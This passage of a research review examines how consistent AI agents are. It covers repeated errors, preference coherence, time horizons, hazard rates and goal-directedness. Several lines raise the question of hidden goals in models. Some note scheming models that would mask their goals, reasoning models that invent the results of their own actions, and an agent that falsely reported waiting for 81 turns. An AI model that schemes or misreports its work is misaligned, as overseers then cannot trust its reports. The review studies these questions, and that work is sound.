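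Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at most two routes on 61% of the questions it got wrong by majority, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent of the four models. So a more accurate model can also be more repetitive in its mistakes. RL that concentrates a model on a few strategies would have this effect, but these models differ in too many other ways to say that RL is the cause.

Some of the repeated errors were scoring mistakes. For example, the scoring program marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". One person checked the cases among the hardest questions that looked consistently wrong, and judged about 30% to be mismatches of this kind. In most of the cases, the agent had settled on an answer that was actually wrong.

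### How far the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflict arises because METR's 83% is a share of all sets of runs, including those in which the model always succeeded, while error-incoherence concerns only errors. Suppose a model gets the same result on every run for 83 out of 100 tasks, and solves each of the other 17 on half its runs. Agreement is then 83% however many of the 83 tasks the model solves, but error-incoherence varies. If the model solves all 83, its only errors are on the other 17 and error-incoherence is 0.5. If it solves 40 and fails 43, error-incoherence is about 0.08.

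The result also depends on whether a researcher records failure for the whole task or for each part of it. If a programming task has ten tests and the model's code passes each one 70% of the time, independently of the others, the code passes all ten in only 3% of runs. A researcher who records only success or failure on the whole task will usually see six failures in six runs, even though the code may fail different tests each time. One who records each test separately will find an error-incoherence of 0.7, because most failed tests would pass on another try. Hägele and colleagues recorded individual tests, while METR reports whole tasks.

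*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared the steps agents took in repeated runs of 19 tasks that required several tools. One of its measures of consistency predicted which tasks the agents got right and another did not, so these studies do not all estimate the same quantity when they measure consistency.

Some disagreement remains after these adjustments. Hägele and colleagues write that failures on hard, long problems tend to be mostly incoherent. But on whole tasks near GPT-5's limit, most failures recur, and Mehta found voting nearly useless for agents that answer questions in several steps. The finding that error-incoherence rises with length is compatible with these results, because incoherence can rise from a low level and still leave most failures repeatable. The broader claim that capable models' failures on such problems are mostly incoherent is not well supported for agents.

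However, repeated failure is weak evidence of a goal. If GPT-5 never completes a task, the simplest explanation is that it can't. Stronger evidence would be a model that reaches the same unintended result by different routes, as a chess engine varies its moves and keeps winning. The closest case in Mehta's data is the 5.5% to 19% of questions on which an agent took four or more routes and the majority answer was wrong. But when several searches on a quiz question end in the same false answer, the agent is more likely to have found the same misleading document than to have pursued a hidden goal.

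## Asking models what they prefer

In this section, "coherence" means preference coherence, or how closely a model's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. Splitting errors into bias and variance requires a right answer, and questions like whether a language model should prefer a kayak or a horse don't have one. But the model's answers to many such questions can still be consistent or contradict each other.

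### From pairs of answers to a ranking

To find out what a model prefers, researchers usually make it choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply with a single letter. The descriptions ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options. The share of answers that pick one option estimates the probability that the model chooses it over the other.

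A model can rank all the outcomes in a single order only if its preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The pizza buyer who swaps in a circle violates transitivity. Completeness is hard to test when a model may only reply "A" or "B", because it can't decline to compare. Mazeika and colleagues instead measure decisiveness, treating a model as more complete the more reliably it picks the same outcome. This measure doesn't distinguish someone who can't rank a job in Rome against one in Oslo from someone who finds them equally good.

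Because answers vary, the ranking has to allow for some randomness. In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse 0 and a ten-dollar note −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model should choose the kayak over the horse with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the kayak over the money with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the variances were 2 instead of 0.5, the kayak would beat the horse only 69% of the time.

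As with Brown and Young's maze agents, researchers fit the averages and variances to some of the model's choices and check how well these numbers predict the rest. The fit will be poor if the choices often form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models, 18 of them open and 5 proprietary. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on those that looked close. To measure transitivity, they drew three outcomes at random and checked whether the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately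 as models got larger.

Larger models also handled gambles more consistently. The utility they gave to a 50% chance of some outcome was closer to the expected utility of the possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of the values are alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

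The low rate of cycles is less impressive than it looks because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a model's answers follow the formula exactly and it is asked once about each pair among three outcomes. If each outcome beats the next 98% of the time, as with the kayak and the ten-dollar note, the answers will form a cycle only about once in 1,800 tries. If the three outcomes are equally good, the answers will form a cycle 25% of the time. A list that contains both kayaks and asteroid impacts has many easy comparisons, so a model can avoid nearly all cycles while being quite unreliable about small differences.

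### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested small differences between outcomes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from the same list, varying one property of each. For example, the quality of a generator someone receives could change, but not the number of generators. They checked the resulting seven-step ladders with another model and kept 100. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, with the options in both orders.

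This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one fixed statement. A curve passes if it never goes down. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and the share of curves with a statistically clear trend from step to step.

| Model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
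|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering matters more than model size. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than the larger Mini and Standard models without it, and Mini beat Standard both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed on 60.0% of its curves, slightly more than Standard with reasoning.

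The evidence on reasoning comes mainly from this one family. Reasoning raised Opus 4.6's score only from 76.0% to 80.1% and lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on size is also hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. They suspect that this training makes the small models more coherent.

The test is very strict. A model that chooses the fourth version 10 times out of 20 and the fifth version 9 times fails on the whole curve. Even a perfectly orderly model, whose true chance of choosing each version rises from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 points, would fail more than 70% of the time if its 20 answers at each step varied independently. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of this chance variation, so the dips in their data probably come more from the wording of particular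 steps than from chance. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining. That is still far above what disorder would produce, because seven different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of rising at every step.

The test can be too lenient because a flat curve also passes. A model that always chose the fixed statement, regardless of which version it was compared with, would get a perfect score. Always making the same choice is sometimes reasonable, since no improvement in a generator makes up for an asteroid. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves but showed a clear trend on only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend by 9 to 12 percentage points. Part of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from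 curves that became flat.

Ajayi and colleagues' less strict measures show much more order. On average, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the actual curve, and 77% of curves had a clear trend. The step number also helped predict choices left out of the fit. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it didn't, the prediction ranked the two correctly 92% of the time, compared with 66% after the step numbers were shuffled. When the models saw two versions from the same ladder side by side, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

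That last figure makes the dips harder to dismiss. If a model prefers the better generator to the ordinary one, the ordinary one to a holiday, and the holiday to the better generator, its preferences are circular. Ajayi and colleagues think current models' preferences are better described as regularities inherited from training data than as coherent values. A noisy ranking, reliable for large differences but not for small ones, would explain both their results and those of Mazeika and colleagues. It would not explain why the models did so much worse on some subjects than on others. With reasoning, they passed on 89% of the curves about life and species and 39% of those about personal freedom, although these categories contain only four and three ladders respectively.

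### Option order and the missing neutral answer

When a model has no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome that letter labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to pick A in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose one option. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each, and the fitted utilities then predict the remaining choices better.

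Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat position bias as a form of incoherence. They had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Six of the models were so biased that they would choose the question in one position at least 76% of the time when both were equally attractive. Without those six, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional work tasks, the correlation among the less biased models was only −0.25, which could not be distinguished from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they count cycles as incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for describing how models answer, but the full trend overstates the evidence that capable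 models have firmer values, because some of it only reflects weak models' tendency to answer by position.

Changes in wording have little effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The preference rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But every variant required the model to choose one of the options.

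A model's stated preferences can depend on whether it is allowed a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers ranked the lives by country, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but it consistently rated them as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, argue more generally that forced choices mix genuine preferences with side effects of the method.

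Neither format clearly gives a truer picture of what a model prefers. Developers train chatbots to say that all lives matter equally, and a forced choice might reveal a leaning that this training covers up. But a habit of breaking ties can also produce consistent choices. A person who has to pick one of two identical cups may always take the one on the left, and an observer who recorded only forced choices could mistake this for a strong attachment. The exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life therefore shows which way GPT-4o leans when it has to choose, but gives no reason to think that the model would sacrifice anyone.

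The ranking may also belong to a persona rather than to the network as a whole. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that different personas of the same model can have radically different preferences.

### What models report about themselves

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. The two often differ in models. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with how often they picked the altruistic option in forced choices. The average rating was equivalent to 77.5%, but the models chose altruistically 65.6% of the time. Models that rated themselves higher tended to choose more altruistically, but the correlation of 0.36 was not statistically significant.

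*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap in medical decisions. For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model how likely the illness was, then worked out which penalties would best explain its decisions. Suppose a missed illness has a penalty of 5, a false alarm 1 and deferral 0.5. If the patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a diagnosis, 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling the illness out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model should defer.

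The costs that the models reported when asked accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the question was asked. The costs inferred from their decisions accounted for 61% to 82%, but some of that advantage is automatic because Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to those decisions. The inferred costs also shifted when the researchers added the probability of illness to the question, even if it was the model's own estimate. The models then behaved as if deferring had a higher cost, although a fixed set of values should not depend on whether the question states the probability.

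Games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict what they would do in the last round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

### From choosing to doing

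A model answering a multiple-choice question doesn't have to act on its choice, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents had to walk to the object they ranked higher. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, but they still didn't have to act on it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios, but Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were hypothetical too. A model has little reason to treat a runaway trolley in a prompt as real.

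Wang and colleagues made their models carry out whatever they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. At equal output lengths, models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like sorting than for creative ones like inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when left to themselves, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nobody seems to have trained these preferences deliberately, yet the preferences determined what the models did next. However, the models gave up nothing by choosing the easier task, so a habit of turning away from dull prompts would explain the results as well as a goal would.

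In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted a ranking for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write competition entries, including essays and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing what a win would fund.

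The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't raise the win rate, and the models wrote no better when winning would save 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated prize. They could write better entries, because those written with an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against those written from the same prompt without it. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the prize.

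Zhou and Ackerman's result is the clearest demonstration that a model can rank its preferences consistently without pursuing what it ranks first. It doesn't show that models never pursue what they prefer. Developers want chatbots to do equally good work for every acceptable purpose, so training may have suppressed the effect Zhou and Ackerman were looking for. They also did not test the most capable models of the time.

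Training can change how a model ranks options without making it choose its top-ranked option more often. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of options rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open questions on which it named its own top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that developers increasingly train models directly for consistency. Better scores on preference tests may therefore partly reflect practice at answering consistently.

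Models' preferences do affect their behaviour when those preferences bear on the answer itself. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences among organisations and other entities predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a test of six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The test first used a forced choice to establish each model's own position. The models argued about equally well for whichever side they were assigned. But when a user who leaned one way asked for advice, all six models shifted their advice towards their own positions, though by very different amounts. A forced choice can thus predict which way a model will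 shift its advice to users, even if the model has no plan to bring about any outcome.

*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to measuring pursuit. In one experiment, models worked as agents on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. The researchers stopped some runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro after 300 turns, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent. Preferences may have made a difference here because the donation resulted directly from the model's actions, whereas in Zhou and Ackerman's competition it was a prize for good writing. Still, persistence alone is weaker evidence of a goal than finding a new route to it.

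## How success falls as tasks get longer

Persistence helps an agent only if it can also keep working effectively through a long task, which is mostly what "coherent" means here. Tests of goal-directedness and goal drift also measure whether a model keeps using its abilities for the goal it was given.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. An agent then gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, this drops below one half at 69 steps. If p is 0.999, it takes 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

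steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from about 7 steps to 69. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length tenfold again. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a test of short questions while the tasks a model can finish keep getting longer.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But the calculation assumes that nothing fixes a mistake. An agent that is 99% accurate on each step and immediately fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes is as likely to finish a task as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none.

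Repairing mistakes can let an agent handle longer tasks, and can also make its success rate level off instead of continuing to fall. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of noticing and recovering. The probability that it is on track settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, and stays there however long the task is. Mistakes it can't undo still limit such an agent. If one mistake in a hundred is permanent, such as deleting a file that has no backup, half of all runs will have made one after about 6,900 steps.

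To notice a mistake, an agent has to compare its work with what the task requires. Making that comparison is part of being goal-directed, so an agent that makes mistakes will usually need some goal-directedness to complete a long task. It needs less when it can get feedback from its environment, as when a programmer sees a test fail.

### METR's time horizon

METR estimates an agent's time horizon in four steps:

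1. Skilled contractors attempt the task. Its length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times.
2. The agent attempts the task several times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates on all the tasks.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

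success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, an agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one long task. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. They are usually also harder than the short ones, so a time horizon measures a mixture of skill and the ability to sustain work over a long task.

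*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first four estimates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last from METR's page of current results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so figures from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

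| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

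From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the horizon doubled at least eight times, or about once every 135 days. This is close to the 131 days METR had estimated for the period since 2023, and much faster than the earlier trend.

The individual figures are less certain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the January version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier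 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks were much longer and more open-ended. Progress continued exponentially on tasks where software can check the result, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. RL is easiest to apply to tasks that software can check, and these are also the tasks where an agent can most easily discover its own mistakes. The ability to complete long programming tasks may therefore not carry over to work where errors only show up much later.

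### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. It should fall over the course of a task if agents repair their mistakes or settle into the work, and rise if mistakes accumulate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of failing in each minute of a task stays constant, with task length measured by how long a human would take. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth.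 For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

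success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The curves cross at the 50% horizon but differ widely elsewhere.

| Hazard | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 93% | 0.1% |
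| Falling, as estimated for agents (k = 0.6) | 84% | 6% |
| Falling, as estimated for people (k = 0.37) | 74% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard shortens the horizon at near-perfect reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon were five hours, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes with a constant hazard, but about 16 seconds if k were 0.6. The logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the curve defined by k and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

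The average hazard across tasks can fall over time even when the hazard within every task is constant, so a falling average doesn't show that agents become safer as they get further into a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%. In the first minute, the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most runs of the riskier tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mostly on the safer tasks and the average risk is down to 1.5%. Ord's first paper had already mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

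Zhao proved that if tasks have unobserved differences in difficulty, a curve with k below 1 could come from tasks with a falling, constant or rising hazard. The curve therefore sets only a lower limit on k within a task.

Running the same task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling as the task goes on. If a task has success probability p, two runs both succeed with probability p², which is also the chance that one run would survive twice the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling the total hazard means doubling the length, so the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. If that share instead matches the single-run rate on tasks of about 1.4 hours, the hazard is rising and k is 2. If it matches the rate on four-hour tasks, the hazard is falling and k is 0.5.

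Using this method on METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The method pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons in the newer dataset, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. It assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be alone.

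### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the last of these assumptions in four experiments. The model had to calculate a chain of numbers, getting each one by multiplying the previous number by an entry from one list and adding an entry from another. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, so the first 24 answers were the same in both.

In the first experiment, the open reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The gap also appeared in two more experiments with new chains. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 31.5 points for the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain.

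For Qwen, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. The longer lists accounted for about half the effect on the second model, and asking that model for more steps seemed to hurt as well. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct number, its error rate fell back to about its level on a short task. Dividing long tasks may therefore help if something checks each result before the next part begins.

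These were small models doing arithmetic, and the results may not apply to agents that write software. But they show that success can fall with length because longer tasks are harder from the start, rather than because mistakes accumulate. METR records only whether a run succeeded at the end, and Zhao proved that such data can't distinguish the two explanations if both fit the data. Recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint would help distinguish them, if the tasks being compared begin in the same way.

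### Carrying out a plan

Most long tasks require a model to work out what to do and then do it. Sinha and colleagues removed the first part. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although the task required no additional knowledge. Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the simple formula, which assumes a constant p, overestimated success.

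To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at that turn when their history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes.

One would expect a text predictor to behave this way. A history of wrong sums suggests a writer who is bad at adding, so the model predicts more wrong sums. Each mistake therefore makes the next one more likely, as well as making the total wrong.

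Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models worked out each turn afresh without their earlier reasoning in the context. Removing old turns also helped models that did not reason, which gives the simpler explanation some support, so it is unclear whether RL gave the models anything like a goal here.

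Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in one go. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six without reasoning. A program of a few lines would do these additions perfectly, so the result is most useful as a measure of how reliably models follow instructions they already understand.

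Success falls more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave credit for partial success. The average score on software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks, which take people up to five minutes, to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. The score on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty when the task is tedious for them but requires few decisions. Giving the agents an additional memory did not improve any model's results on long tasks, and often made them worse.

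Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making orderly progress, by checking for a sudden rise in the variety of tools the agent used over five steps. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. But this measure would miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over, which is one of the most common ways of getting stuck. It could also flag a capable agent that switches tools for good reasons.

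### Errors that nobody repairs

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It gave its own account the colleague's name instead of looking the colleague up, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this case to show how one uncorrected early mistake can make a run fail.

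Researchers traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response ever removed the error. In terms of the simple model of repair, these agents had many chances to recover but never did.

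Some of this follows from Wang and colleagues' choice to study only failed runs. That excluded runs in which an agent recovered from its mistakes, so the results can't show how often agents do so. We should also expect early errors if each run contains several, because the study recorded the earliest one that led to the failure. If such errors occurred at a constant rate, averaging four per run, half of the first errors would fall in the first 17% of a run. So the early errors don't mean that agents become less likely to make them later in a run.

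A language model, Claude, did the tracing. Its results differed from earlier human labels in part because the labels instead mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. A search of the original logs that did not depend on Claude's judgement found that some failures weren't the agents' fault. In 45% of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

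Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. Such errors would probably recur if someone ran the agent again, as many errors do when agents repeat the same task.

### Whether models use the ability they have

A model can fail at a long task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this measure:

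goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one test, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If the model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but actually reaches 16.2 cm, its score is its actual gain over random divided by its possible gain, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. A model that measured less accurately and could reach only 16.2 cm would score 1 if it reached that height.

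Everitt and colleagues tested each ability on its own to find out what a model could achieve, for example by asking only for the height of a block. Every model took more measurements when measuring was the whole task than when it was the first part of a larger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

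The longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They also ranked in roughly the same order on different tests, including one of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. But all the tests involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions.

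A low score doesn't show that a model is incapable of pursuing goals. Developers train models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. A person stacking blocks for a stranger might also stop early. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was pursuing something else.

High scores are also ambiguous, because a scheming model would use all its abilities to build the tower. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of a model's goals as the model becomes more capable.

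### Drifting from a commitment

Goal drift is when an agent gradually departs from its goal during a long task or conversation. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) looked for something similar in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, using a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and stop, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end.

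In 84,540 runs with eight models, agents took the smaller reward 17.6% of the time. About 6% took it at the very start, while the average risk at each later step was below 1%. The risk fell steeply even though every run had the same length and the choice got no harder or easier. But the runs came from different models under different instructions, and some models were much more likely than others to take the smaller reward immediately. As with METR's tasks, the risk may have fallen largely because the agents most likely to take the smaller reward had already done so.

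When agents stopped waiting for a marshmallow in the first few steps, 43% of the reasons they gave were impulse or craving. In the last few steps that fell to 16%, and fatigue and weighing costs and benefits were more common. A language model doesn't get tired of waiting, so these reasons are better understood as what a person in that position might say.

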